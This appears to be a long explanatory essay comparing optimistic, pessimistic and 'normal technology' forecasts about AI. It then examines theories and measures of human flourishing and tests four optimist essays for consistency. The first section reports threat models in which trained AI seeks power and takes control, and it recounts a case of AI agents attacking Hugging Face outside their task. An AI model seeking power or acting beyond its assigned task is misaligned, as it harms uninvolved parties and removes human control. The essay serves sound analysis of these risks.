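# Testing optimistic and pessimistic forecasts about AI, and what they mean by human flourishing

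## The dispute over AI's long-run effects

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or diagnosing a disease. People who build and study it disagree sharply about its long-run effects. Some expect long, healthy and free lives for nearly everyone. Others expect human extinction, and still others expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did. Companies and governments already act on these expectations when they decide how fast to build AI and what to forbid.

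Nearly all the parties, including the two scholars who call AI "normal", expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The parties disagree about how quickly the change will come and who will be in charge afterwards.

### Four positions

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, expect enormous benefits if people manage the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do from a computer, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might be one or two years off, though possibly much further. He then asks what a national security adviser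 should fear if such a country suddenly appeared. The AI might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use it to cause destruction, or a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it behaved peacefully, it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, and the speed of change might destabilise society in ways nobody planned. Amodei thinks the odds are good, though he gives no number, and his forecast depends heavily on people acting decisively and carefully.

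Altman used to sound calmer. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was much less weird than one would expect. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes more of the essay, including its claims that the change happens bit by bit and that "we'll all get better stuff". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that things will not be fine by default.

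Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, state the starkest version of that reply in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In their view, catastrophe is the default because it could happen without anyone intending harm and without a freak accident.

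Amodei sets out the usual argument for this view before rejecting it. In this argument, developers train an AI to reach many different goals in many different settings, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. More power helps with any of these goals, so training gives the AI either a general tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning that leads it to power in one task after another. The AI then treats the real world as another task, and the same tendency leaves it in control of the world's resources, with humanity powerless or dead as a side effect.

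Amodei objects that the pessimists' argument hides an assumption that an AI pursues a single narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers find that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the human writing they learn from, and that later training seems to select among these characters more than it installs a new goal. A commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, answered that the single-minded goal is a conclusion the pessimists have argued for carefully, not a hidden assumption. That is a fair complaint about the label, but it doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true. Amodei's evidence comes from present models, while the pessimists' argument is about much more capable ones.

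He also keeps a weaker version of the worry. AI models already develop strange behaviour that nobody wanted. Some of it will be persistent and some will be destructive, and that combination can be dangerous even if no particular story about power-seeking is true. He therefore agrees with the book that AI could destroy humanity, but disagrees with it about how likely that is and whether careful engineering can prevent it.

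Humanity might also lose control without a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well because they depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. People influence these systems openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the systems can't run without them, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

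AI could remove people's influence over the economy and government. Firms that keep people involved in every decision would lose to competitors that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Economic power also brings influence over laws and public opinion, so a loss in one area would speed up the loss in the others. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two endings. In "relative disempowerment", people grow richer through shares or state payments, while wages' share of national income falls towards zero and machines make more and more of the decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford basic needs while the economy booms.

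The term "existential catastrophe" usually covers human extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but studies differ on what else it includes. Some also count a permanent loss of human influence. Two people with identical expectations about the future can therefore report very different probabilities of existential catastrophe if only one of them counts an outcome in which humanity is rich but powerless.

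Some people inside the industry share this worry. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a November 2026 essay that gives its author's views and not the company's, describes a firm that runs better without human managers, so its owners stop controlling it. Competition then spreads this practice through the world economy. The author thinks humans might "benefit tremendously" from this or might slide into irrelevance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes the gradual accounts, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while human influence shrinks.

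The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to take decades to produce large economic effects. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not imply small effects. They distinguish between invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built on those methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products through firms and habits). They think each has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

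Two of their examples show the kind of friction they mean. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis. The other example is an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now more than two years old and the products have changed a lot, so the case rests mainly on the historical pattern.

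Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of human work. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They present all this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

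### Hope and fear in the same person

A single line from pessimist to optimist hides important differences between these people. Doom or Bloom, a website where visitors can map their own view of AI, lists public figures between those two words, starting with Yudkowsky and Soares. Next come Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting superhuman AI within years, and Ed Zitron, a writer known for calling the AI boom a bubble. If the order is a ranking, it puts Kokotajlo, who fears that AI will work, beside Zitron, who thinks it mostly doesn't. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Amodei's warnings with the view of Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called them nonsense, although few people have promised more from AI than Amodei.

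Amodei wrote a hopeful essay about AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and later one about its risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he expresses both hope and worry. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, but worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asks the industry to slow down because AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task.

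One person can be both more optimistic and more pessimistic about AI than another. Suppose Anna gives a 70% chance to enormous benefit, 20% to catastrophe and 10% to something in between, while Ben, who expects AI to be a normal technology, gives 10%, 5% and 85%. Anna thinks enormous benefit and catastrophe are both more likely than Ben does.

Amodei and Altman moved further towards supporting limits on AI in the last months of 2026. In October, Altman described three possible futures to his staff, according to a report by The Information relayed in Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* (2026). In the one he called terrible, a single company uses self-improving AI to shut out every rival. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that building smarter AI remains imperative,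 but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises the essay as saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legal speed limits on self-improvement. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Neither Altman nor Amodei has retracted his promises about AI's benefits. Either they now think AI is more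 dangerous or they are more willing to talk about the danger, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

The "normal technology" camp has shifted a little too, at least in emphasis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that their thesis holds even if AI learns to improve itself. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds unless there is a discontinuity, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He added that he is not very worried about this.

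### Scenarios, forecasts and base rates

Most of the statements above are too loose to test. Four terms help to tighten them.

A scenario is a story of how events could unfold, with no probability attached. It can be vivid and useful without showing whether its author thinks it has a 5% or a 60% chance. The best-known example is AI 2027, from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes it as a scenario in which AI agents outdo humans at virtually every task within two years and the United States and China fall into an arms race.

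A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 95% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened, are about exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A machine could pass all of these exams and change very little else.

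A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Amodei objects to describing AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what people do. Conditional forecasts can express that dependence. Suppose the chance of catastrophe by 2040 is 10% if companies race and 4% if they slow down (both figures are invented), and that racing and slowing are equally likely. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 4% = 7%. Someone given only the overall figure can't tell that slowing down cuts the risk by more than half. A second forecaster who accepts both conditional figures but thinks a race 90% likely would give an overall chance of 9.4%. The two would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, although they differ only on the political question of how likely companies are to race.

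A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases. Electric power brought almost no visible gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor add computers and the internet, which also took decades to spread through the economy. The base rate for slow spread is therefore 100%, but the class is very small, with only three cases, and whether AI belongs in it is part of the dispute.

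### Three claims in one

A claim about AI's long-run effects usually combines claims about what AI will be able to do, how that will affect society, and whether the result is good. People who agree on the first can still disagree on the other two.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI may one day do every task that people do for pay today. Kulveit and colleagues start from something close to that premise but reach a different conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that whatever machines take over will become cheap, and that people will move to work machines do not yet do, including kinds of work that do not exist today. On this view, people still have work and keep control, though familiar troubles such as inequality remain. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people more complex ones to move into, whereas a machine that can do nearly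 all mental work would not. They expect humanity to lose control as a result.

A forecaster who is right about the technology can still be wrong about its social effects. In 2021 Kokotajlo published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and those about its social effects mostly wrong in direction. They are his opponents, but they report that he conceded the point. Altman has made a similar admission. After his company released GPT-4 in 2023, he expected a rapid upheaval in the software industry. In an August 2026 interview, published in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He still copies, pastes and keeps his to-do lists by hand, although his company's AI agent could do these things for him.

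People can agree on the other two claims and still disagree about the third. If relative disempowerment came about as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, everyone's income would rise, but humans would have hardly any say in where the economy goes. They call this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level, while someone who judges a society by its incomes would call it a success. More evidence about AI would not bring them closer, because they disagree about what makes a life go well.

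## How human flourishing is defined and measured

Flourishing means that a person's life goes well for that person. Philosophers usually call this well-being and distinguish it from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of donating to charity, which may be morally good and may help the recipient, though whether it is good for the giver remains an open question. A theory of well-being identifies what is good for people in itself, rather than only as a means to something else. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something that is only a means.

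Anyone who predicts that AI will make lives better relies on some such theory, even if they don't state it. The choice of theory often hardly matters, since a cure for a painful disease is good under all of them. The theories conflict mainly over unfamiliar futures, such as those that writers on advanced AI describe.

### Four theories of a good life

Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Pleasure includes the enjoyment of food and sex, and also of solving a problem or helping a friend. The main reason to believe hedonism is that it's hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it.

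Jeremy Bentham, who gave hedonism its simplest form, valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration. On his view, the life of a barely conscious oyster that feels only very faint pleasure would be better than eighty years of a fulfilling human life if the oyster lived long enough. Yet many people say they would never choose the oyster's life, however long it lasted. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, have a higher quality that no amount of animal pleasure can match. Critics reply that if nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, then pleasure is not the only thing that matters.

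The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the standard objection to hedonism in 1974. He imagined an "experience machine" that stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people should not plug in for life, because they want to actually do things and have real friends. Hedonists answer that people may refuse because they distrust the technology or feel duties to people outside, and that people who imagine they are already in the machine are much more willing to stay. These answers are weaker against another version of the case. Person A lives a happy and accomplished life, and a machine plays a recording of A's experiences to person B, who has lived in the machine since birth. Because B also gets a small jolt of extra pleasure at the end, hedonism implies that B has the better life.

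Desire theories avoid this result because they hold that a life goes well when people get what they want, whether or not they know they have it. A parent who wants her child to live is better off if the child is alive, even if she wrongly believes the child is dead. The view is appealing because it lets each person decide what is good for her.

Desires adapt to circumstances. Someone who grows up with no chance of schooling may stop wanting it, and under a desire theory the lack of schooling is then no loss. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) includes adaptation to oppression among its objections to judging AI by how well it satisfies people's preferences. A technology that changes what people want raises the same problem. The simplest desire theory implies that taking an addictive drug would be good for someone if the addict's desires were strong and easy to satisfy.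 A defender of the theory can give more weight to the desires people have now, but that also discounts harmless changes of mind, as when a child who wants to be a firefighter grows up to prefer teaching.

Objective list theories hold that several things are good for anyone, typically happiness, close relationships, knowledge and achievement. They explain what is missing from the life of someone whose happy experiences are all simulated by a machine, and why an addict whose desires are satisfied may still have a bad life. The standard objection, known as alienation, is that a life can have the goods on the list without seeming good for the person living it. A hermit who doesn't want friends seems to gain nothing from having them, and a miserable person who has everything else on the list doesn't seem to have a good life. Some philosophers therefore count an item as good for a person only if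 that person also appreciates it.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum focus instead on capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. The approach respects choice without relying on desires that hardship has shaped. Someone who has stopped wanting schooling because they could never get it still counts as lacking the opportunity.

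Critics of the capability approach ask which capabilities count and who decides. Nussbaum lists ten, including health, play and control over one's political and material surroundings. Sen declined to set a list and left the choice to public discussion, so his version can't be used to assess flourishing until that discussion has happened. Being able to have something is also different from having it, so a person with every opportunity may still be lonely and in pain.

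These theories explain the disagreement about "relative disempowerment", the outcome in which people grow rich while machines make the decisions. A hedonist would call it a success if people enjoyed their lives. A desire theorist would ask whether people minded losing their influence and, if they didn't, should also ask how they came to accept it. Someone who accepts Nussbaum's list would count the loss of political control as a harm whether or not people minded.

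### What the common measures count

A measure of flourishing is the quantity an author uses to judge whether an outcome is better or worse. Income is the easiest to obtain. Richer people can buy more of what they want, and Tasioulas writes that economists and governments use wealth as a measurable proxy for satisfied preferences. But income leaves out things that markets supply badly, such as access to justice and a sustainable environment.

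Healthy lifespan is the expected length of life minus the time lost to illness. If a person lives to 80 and spends the last ten years in what statisticians rate as half of full health, she has 75 healthy years. The figure doesn't measure what she did with them. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which draws on Sen's work, combines lifespan with schooling and income.

Other measures rely on people's own judgement. For the life evaluation ladder, interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they stand on. The World Happiness Report has ranked countries by the answers since 2012, and Finland came first in 2026 for the ninth year running. For a similar measure, people rate their satisfaction with life as a whole from 0 to 10.

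The two questions sound alike, but people seem to think mainly of money and status when they answer the ladder question. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) compared both with eleven other questions about people's lives, using answers from 197,036 people. In all 22 countries, life satisfaction correlated more strongly with the other answers, on average, than the ladder did. Its average correlation with meaning and purpose was 0.52, against 0.41 for the ladder, where 1 would be a perfect match. For financial and material stability, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.33.

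The eleven questions come from an index by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who co-wrote the paper. He defines flourishing as how close a person comes to a state in which every aspect of their life is good, including their community and surroundings. The index has two questions on each of six topics: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10, and their score is the average. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) treat the first five topics as good in themselves and financial security as a means to them. They also argue that many of AI's potential benefits are only means, while many of its threats are to things that are good in themselves. Cures for disease are an exception, since health is one of the five.

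Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, who edit the World Happiness Report, reject the index in *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*. They argue that most of its parts, such as health and relationships, are causes of well-being rather than well-being itself, which they define as the quality of life as people experience it. An objective list theorist would reply that friendship is part of a good life even if it raises nobody's score. Padgett and colleagues' evidence that answers about satisfaction closely match the index is therefore a reason to prefer that question only for someone who already accepts the index as the right measure of flourishing.

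### Whether growth makes people happier

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people within a country tend to report more happiness, but that average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen as the country grew richer. This is the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people compare themselves with others, so a rise in everyone's income leaves each person's position unchanged. People may also get used to what they have.

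Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that average well-being was clearly higher in richer countries, with no income level beyond which the advantage stopped. Well-being also tended to rise as countries' economies grew. It rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000, went with about the same gain. They accepted that the United States was an exception, because happiness there had not risen with economic growth.

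Easterlin and four colleagues answered in 2010 that happiness and income rise and fall together over a few years, as economies grow and shrink, but that over ten years or more, countries with faster growth don't see a greater rise in happiness. Both sides can therefore accept that an extra dollar does less for the rich than for the poor. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) cites Easterlin for diminishing returns, but his claim about whole countries is stronger.

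The difference matters for a forecast of an economic boom. If each doubling of income adds half a step on the ladder (an invented figure), a tenfold rise in everyone's income, or about 3.3 doublings, would add about 1.7 steps. If Easterlin is right about the long run, it would add roughly nothing. Comparing rich and poor countries cannot settle which is right, because rich countries also differ in their health, government and history.

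### How the order of countries changes with the measure

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used the twelve-question index in a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries, mostly in 2023. The table gives the averages for seven of these countries and their ranks among all 22.

| Country | Average without the two financial questions | Average with all twelve questions |
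|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 (1st) | 8.10 (1st) |
| Mexico | 8.19 (2nd) | 7.64 (4th) |
| Poland | 7.63 (8th) | 7.55 (5th) |
| India | 7.43 (12th) | 6.87 (19th) |
| United States | 7.18 (15th) | 7.11 (12th) |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18th) | 7.10 (13th) |
| Japan | 5.93 (22nd) | 5.89 (22nd) |

Including the financial questions in the flourishing score moves India from above the United States to below it. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* reports that income per person in the 22 countries ranges from $1,326 in Tanzania to $80,412 in the United States. Yet Tanzania's average on all twelve questions is 7.19, slightly higher than the American average.

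Of these measures, meaning follows income the least. VanderWeele (2025) reports in *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study* that people in countries with a higher income per person tend to say they find less meaning in life. Sweden ranks second of the 22 countries on the ladder but 19th on meaning. In an earlier study, Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found a correlation of −0.33 between countries' average sense of meaning and their average life satisfaction, although individuals who find more meaning in life tend to be more satisfied.

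Researchers have two explanations for why people in poorer countries report more meaning in life. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* proposes that religion helps people cope with misery, so poor countries are more religious and their people report more meaning. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* treats the same correlation as a sign that societies that pursue happiness may give up other good things. If the first explanation is right, some of the meaning lost as countries grow richer came from a way of coping that people no longer need. VanderWeele and colleagues argue that societies should look for ways to have both growth and meaning, but they do not claim that growth lowers meaning.

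Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Padgett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses*, explain that when researchers tested the questions, people in different countries understood some of them differently, so the answers are related but not identical measures. VanderWeele and colleagues warn readers not to treat the order as a ranking. Small gaps call for particular caution, since only 0.04 points separate Argentina in 10th place from Sweden in 13th. Japan's low scores are harder to attribute to a habit of choosing middling numbers, because the same pattern appears in yes-or-no questions.

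The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health wrote in its summary of the Global Flourishing Study that Israel and Hong Kong were the only high-income countries in the top half. That overlooks Poland, which the World Bank also classes as high-income. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* casts more doubt on the idea that rich countries flourish less. It uses a larger dataset, covering 1.2 million people in 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, and an index of happiness, health, purpose, character and social life. New Zealand, Ireland, Australia and Canada score highest. Australia ranks third of 162 on this index but 19th of 22 in the Global Flourishing Study when the financial questions are excluded.

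The larger dataset confirms that the measures give different rankings. Indonesia is 10th on flourishing and 89th on the ladder, while Denmark is 13th on flourishing and 1st on the ladder. Two indexes called "flourishing" can therefore put countries in very different orders, depending on which questions their designers chose.

### How a change of weights reverses a verdict

The same thing can happen when we compare two futures. The scores below, from 0 to 10, are invented. In future A, machines run a booming economy and people have little say in it. In future B, growth is slower and people keep control.

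| Measure | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | 6 |
| Healthy lifespan | 9 | 7 |
| Life satisfaction | 7 | 7 |
| Freedom | 3 | 8 |

Suppose Carla gives income a weight of 0.4, healthy lifespan 0.3, life satisfaction 0.2 and freedom 0.1. Future A scores 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.0, and future B scores 6.7. David swaps the weights of income and freedom. With his weights, A scores 6.2 and B scores 7.3, so he prefers B.

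It helps to calculate how much weight freedom needs for B to overtake A. If lifespan and satisfaction keep their weights and freedom has weight *w*, income has weight 0.5 − *w*. A's lead over B is then 3 × (0.5 − *w*) + 0.6 − 5*w*, or 2.1 − 8*w*, so B wins once *w* exceeds about 0.26. An author who prefers A can report this number, and readers can decide whether they would give freedom a higher weight.

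The choice of scale can also implicitly change how much a component counts. If income counts logarithmically, as Stevenson and Wolfers's findings suggest, A's score for income might be 7 instead of 9, and the order would flip at about 0.18. Double counting is another common mistake. Income already affects life satisfaction, so a score that includes both may count part of the same benefit twice.

In any weighted average, a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. Ruan and colleagues propose safeguards against this, and admit that nobody has yet calibrated the weights in their framework. A simple safeguard would be to set a minimum score. If no future may score below 4 on any measure, A fails under Carla's weights too. Tasioulas doubts that the right weights always exist. In his example, teaching may suit a person better than surgery even if no single profession is best for her. Some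 futures may be incomparable in the same way.

Someone must also choose the weights. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) note that what makes a good life varies with culture and personal development. They warn that AI systems built to promote flourishing could become paternalistic if their designers fixed one definition of it for everyone. Forecasters have less power than designers, but they should still state their weights before scoring the futures, because otherwise they can easily choose weights that favour the future they already prefer.

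### Whose lives count

Comparing futures by the scores of individual lives requires choosing how to combine those scores. Suppose one future has 10 billion people whose lives score 8 on average, and another has 30 billion whose lives score 6. The first ranks higher by average score, but the second ranks higher by total score, 180 billion to 80 billion.

Even that total depends on treating a life at 0 as neither good nor bad for the person living it. Philosophers allow that a life can be worse than no life at all, and zero on a survey doesn't necessarily mark where that begins. If the neutral point is 5, each future totals 30 billion points above it. If it is higher than 5, the smaller population also has the higher total.

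Whether to count future people matters most when a forecast includes extinction. Two people can accept the same probability of extinction and still disagree enormously about how bad it would be. One may count only the deaths of people alive today and the years they would lose, while the other also counts all the good lives that would have followed.

Averages also reveal little about the worst off. *Flourishing in Sweden* (Bittár, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026) found lower scores among younger adults, women and people born abroad, despite high national scores. In the Global Flourishing Study, employed Americans score 1.50 points higher than unemployed Americans, a wider gap than the 0.99 points between the United States and Indonesia. In Kenya, the gap between employed and unemployed people is only 0.09 points. These figures don't show what would happen if machines replaced most workers. Unhappiness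 can cause people to lose their jobs, and losing a job when nearly everyone else has one may feel different from living in a society where few people work.

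## Whether the optimists keep to one measure of flourishing

A writer can promise that AI will lengthen people's lives, excuse job losses because goods will be cheap, and answer worries about purpose by predicting that people will feel satisfied. These claims may all be true, but they don't show that people's lives will be better overall, because the writer has switched from lifespan to income to satisfaction without saying how much of one is worth giving up for another.

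Four optimistic texts show where this happens and how much it matters. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the world five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, if everything goes right. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicts that science and the economy will speed up enormously while people go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023) lists his beliefs about technology and free markets. He seems to stand by the manifesto, since in January 2026 a16z, the investment firm he co-founded, reposted a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left for people to do if AI went well and made their labour obsolete.

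### The consistency test

The test takes five steps:

1. List the benefits the author promises.
2. Beside each benefit, name the measure of flourishing that makes it a benefit, such as healthy years, income, life satisfaction or freedom.
3. Look for a change of measure midway, especially where the author answers an objection.
4. Separate means from ends by asking whether anyone would want the benefit if it led to nothing else.
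5. Check that the author counts losses by the same measure as gains.

An author can use several measures and still pass the test. An objective list theorist, for example, can promise more health, friendship and knowledge, and fails only by dropping a measure when it gives an unwelcome result. The most common mistake in applying the test is to treat a slogan as a whole theory. Readers can avoid this by looking for one theory that would cover all of a text's promises before calling it inconsistent.

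A change of measure is hard to notice when the word stays the same. Amodei predicts that AI could double the human lifespan to 150 years. He says this would continue a trend, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century. But life expectancy is an average. If half the people in a country die at 5 and the other half at 75, life expectancy is 40. If the children also lived to 75, it would rise to 75, although no adult would live longer than before. To raise it from 75 to 150, adults would have to live twice as long.

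Amodei acknowledges that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing childhood deaths and that the next ones would have to come from slowing ageing. The two kinds of gain may also differ in value. A hedonist would count every extra happy year equally, while someone who wants everyone to have the chance to grow up, learn and love would care more about helping a child reach 75 than about giving an adult another 75 years.

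Amodei makes a smaller slip in his figures on poverty, where he switches from a country's total output (GDP) to its output per person. He imagines GDP growing by 20% a year in developing countries, and thinks this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present GDP per person in 5 to 10 years. The region starts from about $2,000 per person. Ten years of 20% growth would raise that to about $12,400, close to China's level, but only if the 20% is growth per person. If total GDP grows by 20% a year and the population by 2.5%, GDP per person reaches about $9,700. That would still be an extraordinary gain, and Amodei calls it a dream scenario.

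### What the four texts promise

| Text | Promise | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Cures for most diseases, lives of 150 years | Health and lifespan | Theories disagree about how much very long lives add |
| Amodei | More moments of love, beauty and inspiration | Felt experience | Whether the experience must be of something real |
| Amodei | Stronger democracy and legal rights | Political freedom | What keeps people powerful once nobody needs their work |
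| Altman | Faster science and "better stuff" | Discovery and consumption | Both are means |
| Altman | Future jobs that feel important | Satisfaction | Whether anyone needs the work |
| Andreessen | Goods as cheap as pencils | Prices | He rejects a comfortable life without work |
| Andreessen | Freedom to shape one's own life | Range of choices | No way to compare it with the choices machines take over |
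| Bostrom | A world that no longer needs human labour | None fixed in advance | Which activities would still be worth doing |

Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth". His wording makes growth a means to other things, including vitality, knowledge and well-being. Yet he measures abundance by falling prices, and expects quality of life to soar as more and more prices approach zero. He is plainly right about people who can't afford medicine. But friendship has no price that could fall, and technology can't add seats to a parliament or houses to a particular beach. An otherwise critical Fortune article (2023) grants that the vision is attractive.

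Altman also doesn't explain what overall progress consists of, though he calls scientific progress its biggest driver. He expects whole classes of jobs to go away, and he warns that a small flaw could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is therefore unfair to describe his central thesis as AI being "all upside". But he is inconsistent when he weighs the lost jobs against the prospect that a much richer world could consider new policies, because he measures the loss in work and the gain in money.

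Amodei separates means from ends more carefully. He chose his five fields for their potential to improve people's lives directly. He also writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world while doing little for everyone else, so he cares about who benefits, not only about total growth.

### Where the measure changes

Andreessen changes his measure when he turns to people who don't work. He thinks a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would turn people into "zoo animals", because people are meant to be useful, productive and proud. He also names as his enemy the Last Man, a figure from the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche who lives longest, is neither rich nor poor, and claims to have discovered happiness. If Andreessen despises him, he must value something besides long life, satisfaction and freedom from poverty. Elsewhere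 in the manifesto he endorses the Greek ideal of flourishing through excellence, which is a respectable view of a good life but not something that falling prices measure.

Altman judges future jobs by how they feel to the people doing them. He expects that jobs a thousand years from now would look fake to people today, but has no doubt that they will feel important and satisfying to those who do them. Later in the same essay, he calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term preferences and override what they want in the long term. By that standard, people would have to find their jobs satisfying and also want, on reflection, to spend their lives doing them.

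Amodei's measure changes when he moves from curing mental illness to improving ordinary experience. Curing depression is good on every major theory of flourishing. He then observes that people sometimes have extraordinary moments of love, creative inspiration or transcendence, that drugs can trigger some of them, and that such moments could fill a larger part of people's lives. A hedonist would welcome this without reservation. For others it depends on the cause, since a person who feels inspired but creates nothing is rather like someone in Nozick's experience machine. Amodei compares this promise with "biological freedom", people's control over their own bodies, so he might answer that people should be free to choose, but that answer appeals to the value of the choice instead of the value of the experience.

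The optimists' texts are weakest when they discuss losses. Andreessen concedes that machines remove choice from people's lives by making decisions for them, but he argues that the freedom people gain from material abundance more than offsets this. These are different kinds of freedom. A woman may have far more products and holidays to choose from while an algorithm decides whether she gets a loan or a prison sentence. To claim that one freedom outweighs the other, Andreessen needs a way to compare them, and he doesn't offer one.

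Andreessen is also inconsistent about deaths. He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that preventing AI which would have saved people is a form of murder. If lives are the measure, he should also count the deaths that faster development might cause. He leaves them out, and lists "existential risk" among the names of what he calls a demoralization campaign.

Amodei does better on this step in at least one place, where he says which of two conflicting goods should give way. He worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits, as some refuse vaccines, and could fall so far behind that they form an underclass. He still thinks it would be wrong to coerce them, which puts their freedom ahead of their health.

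### Work and meaning once machines do most tasks

Paid work gives people an income, something absorbing to do, and the knowledge that somebody needs them. Machines could take away any one of these and leave the others. People often treat an argument about one as an argument about all three.

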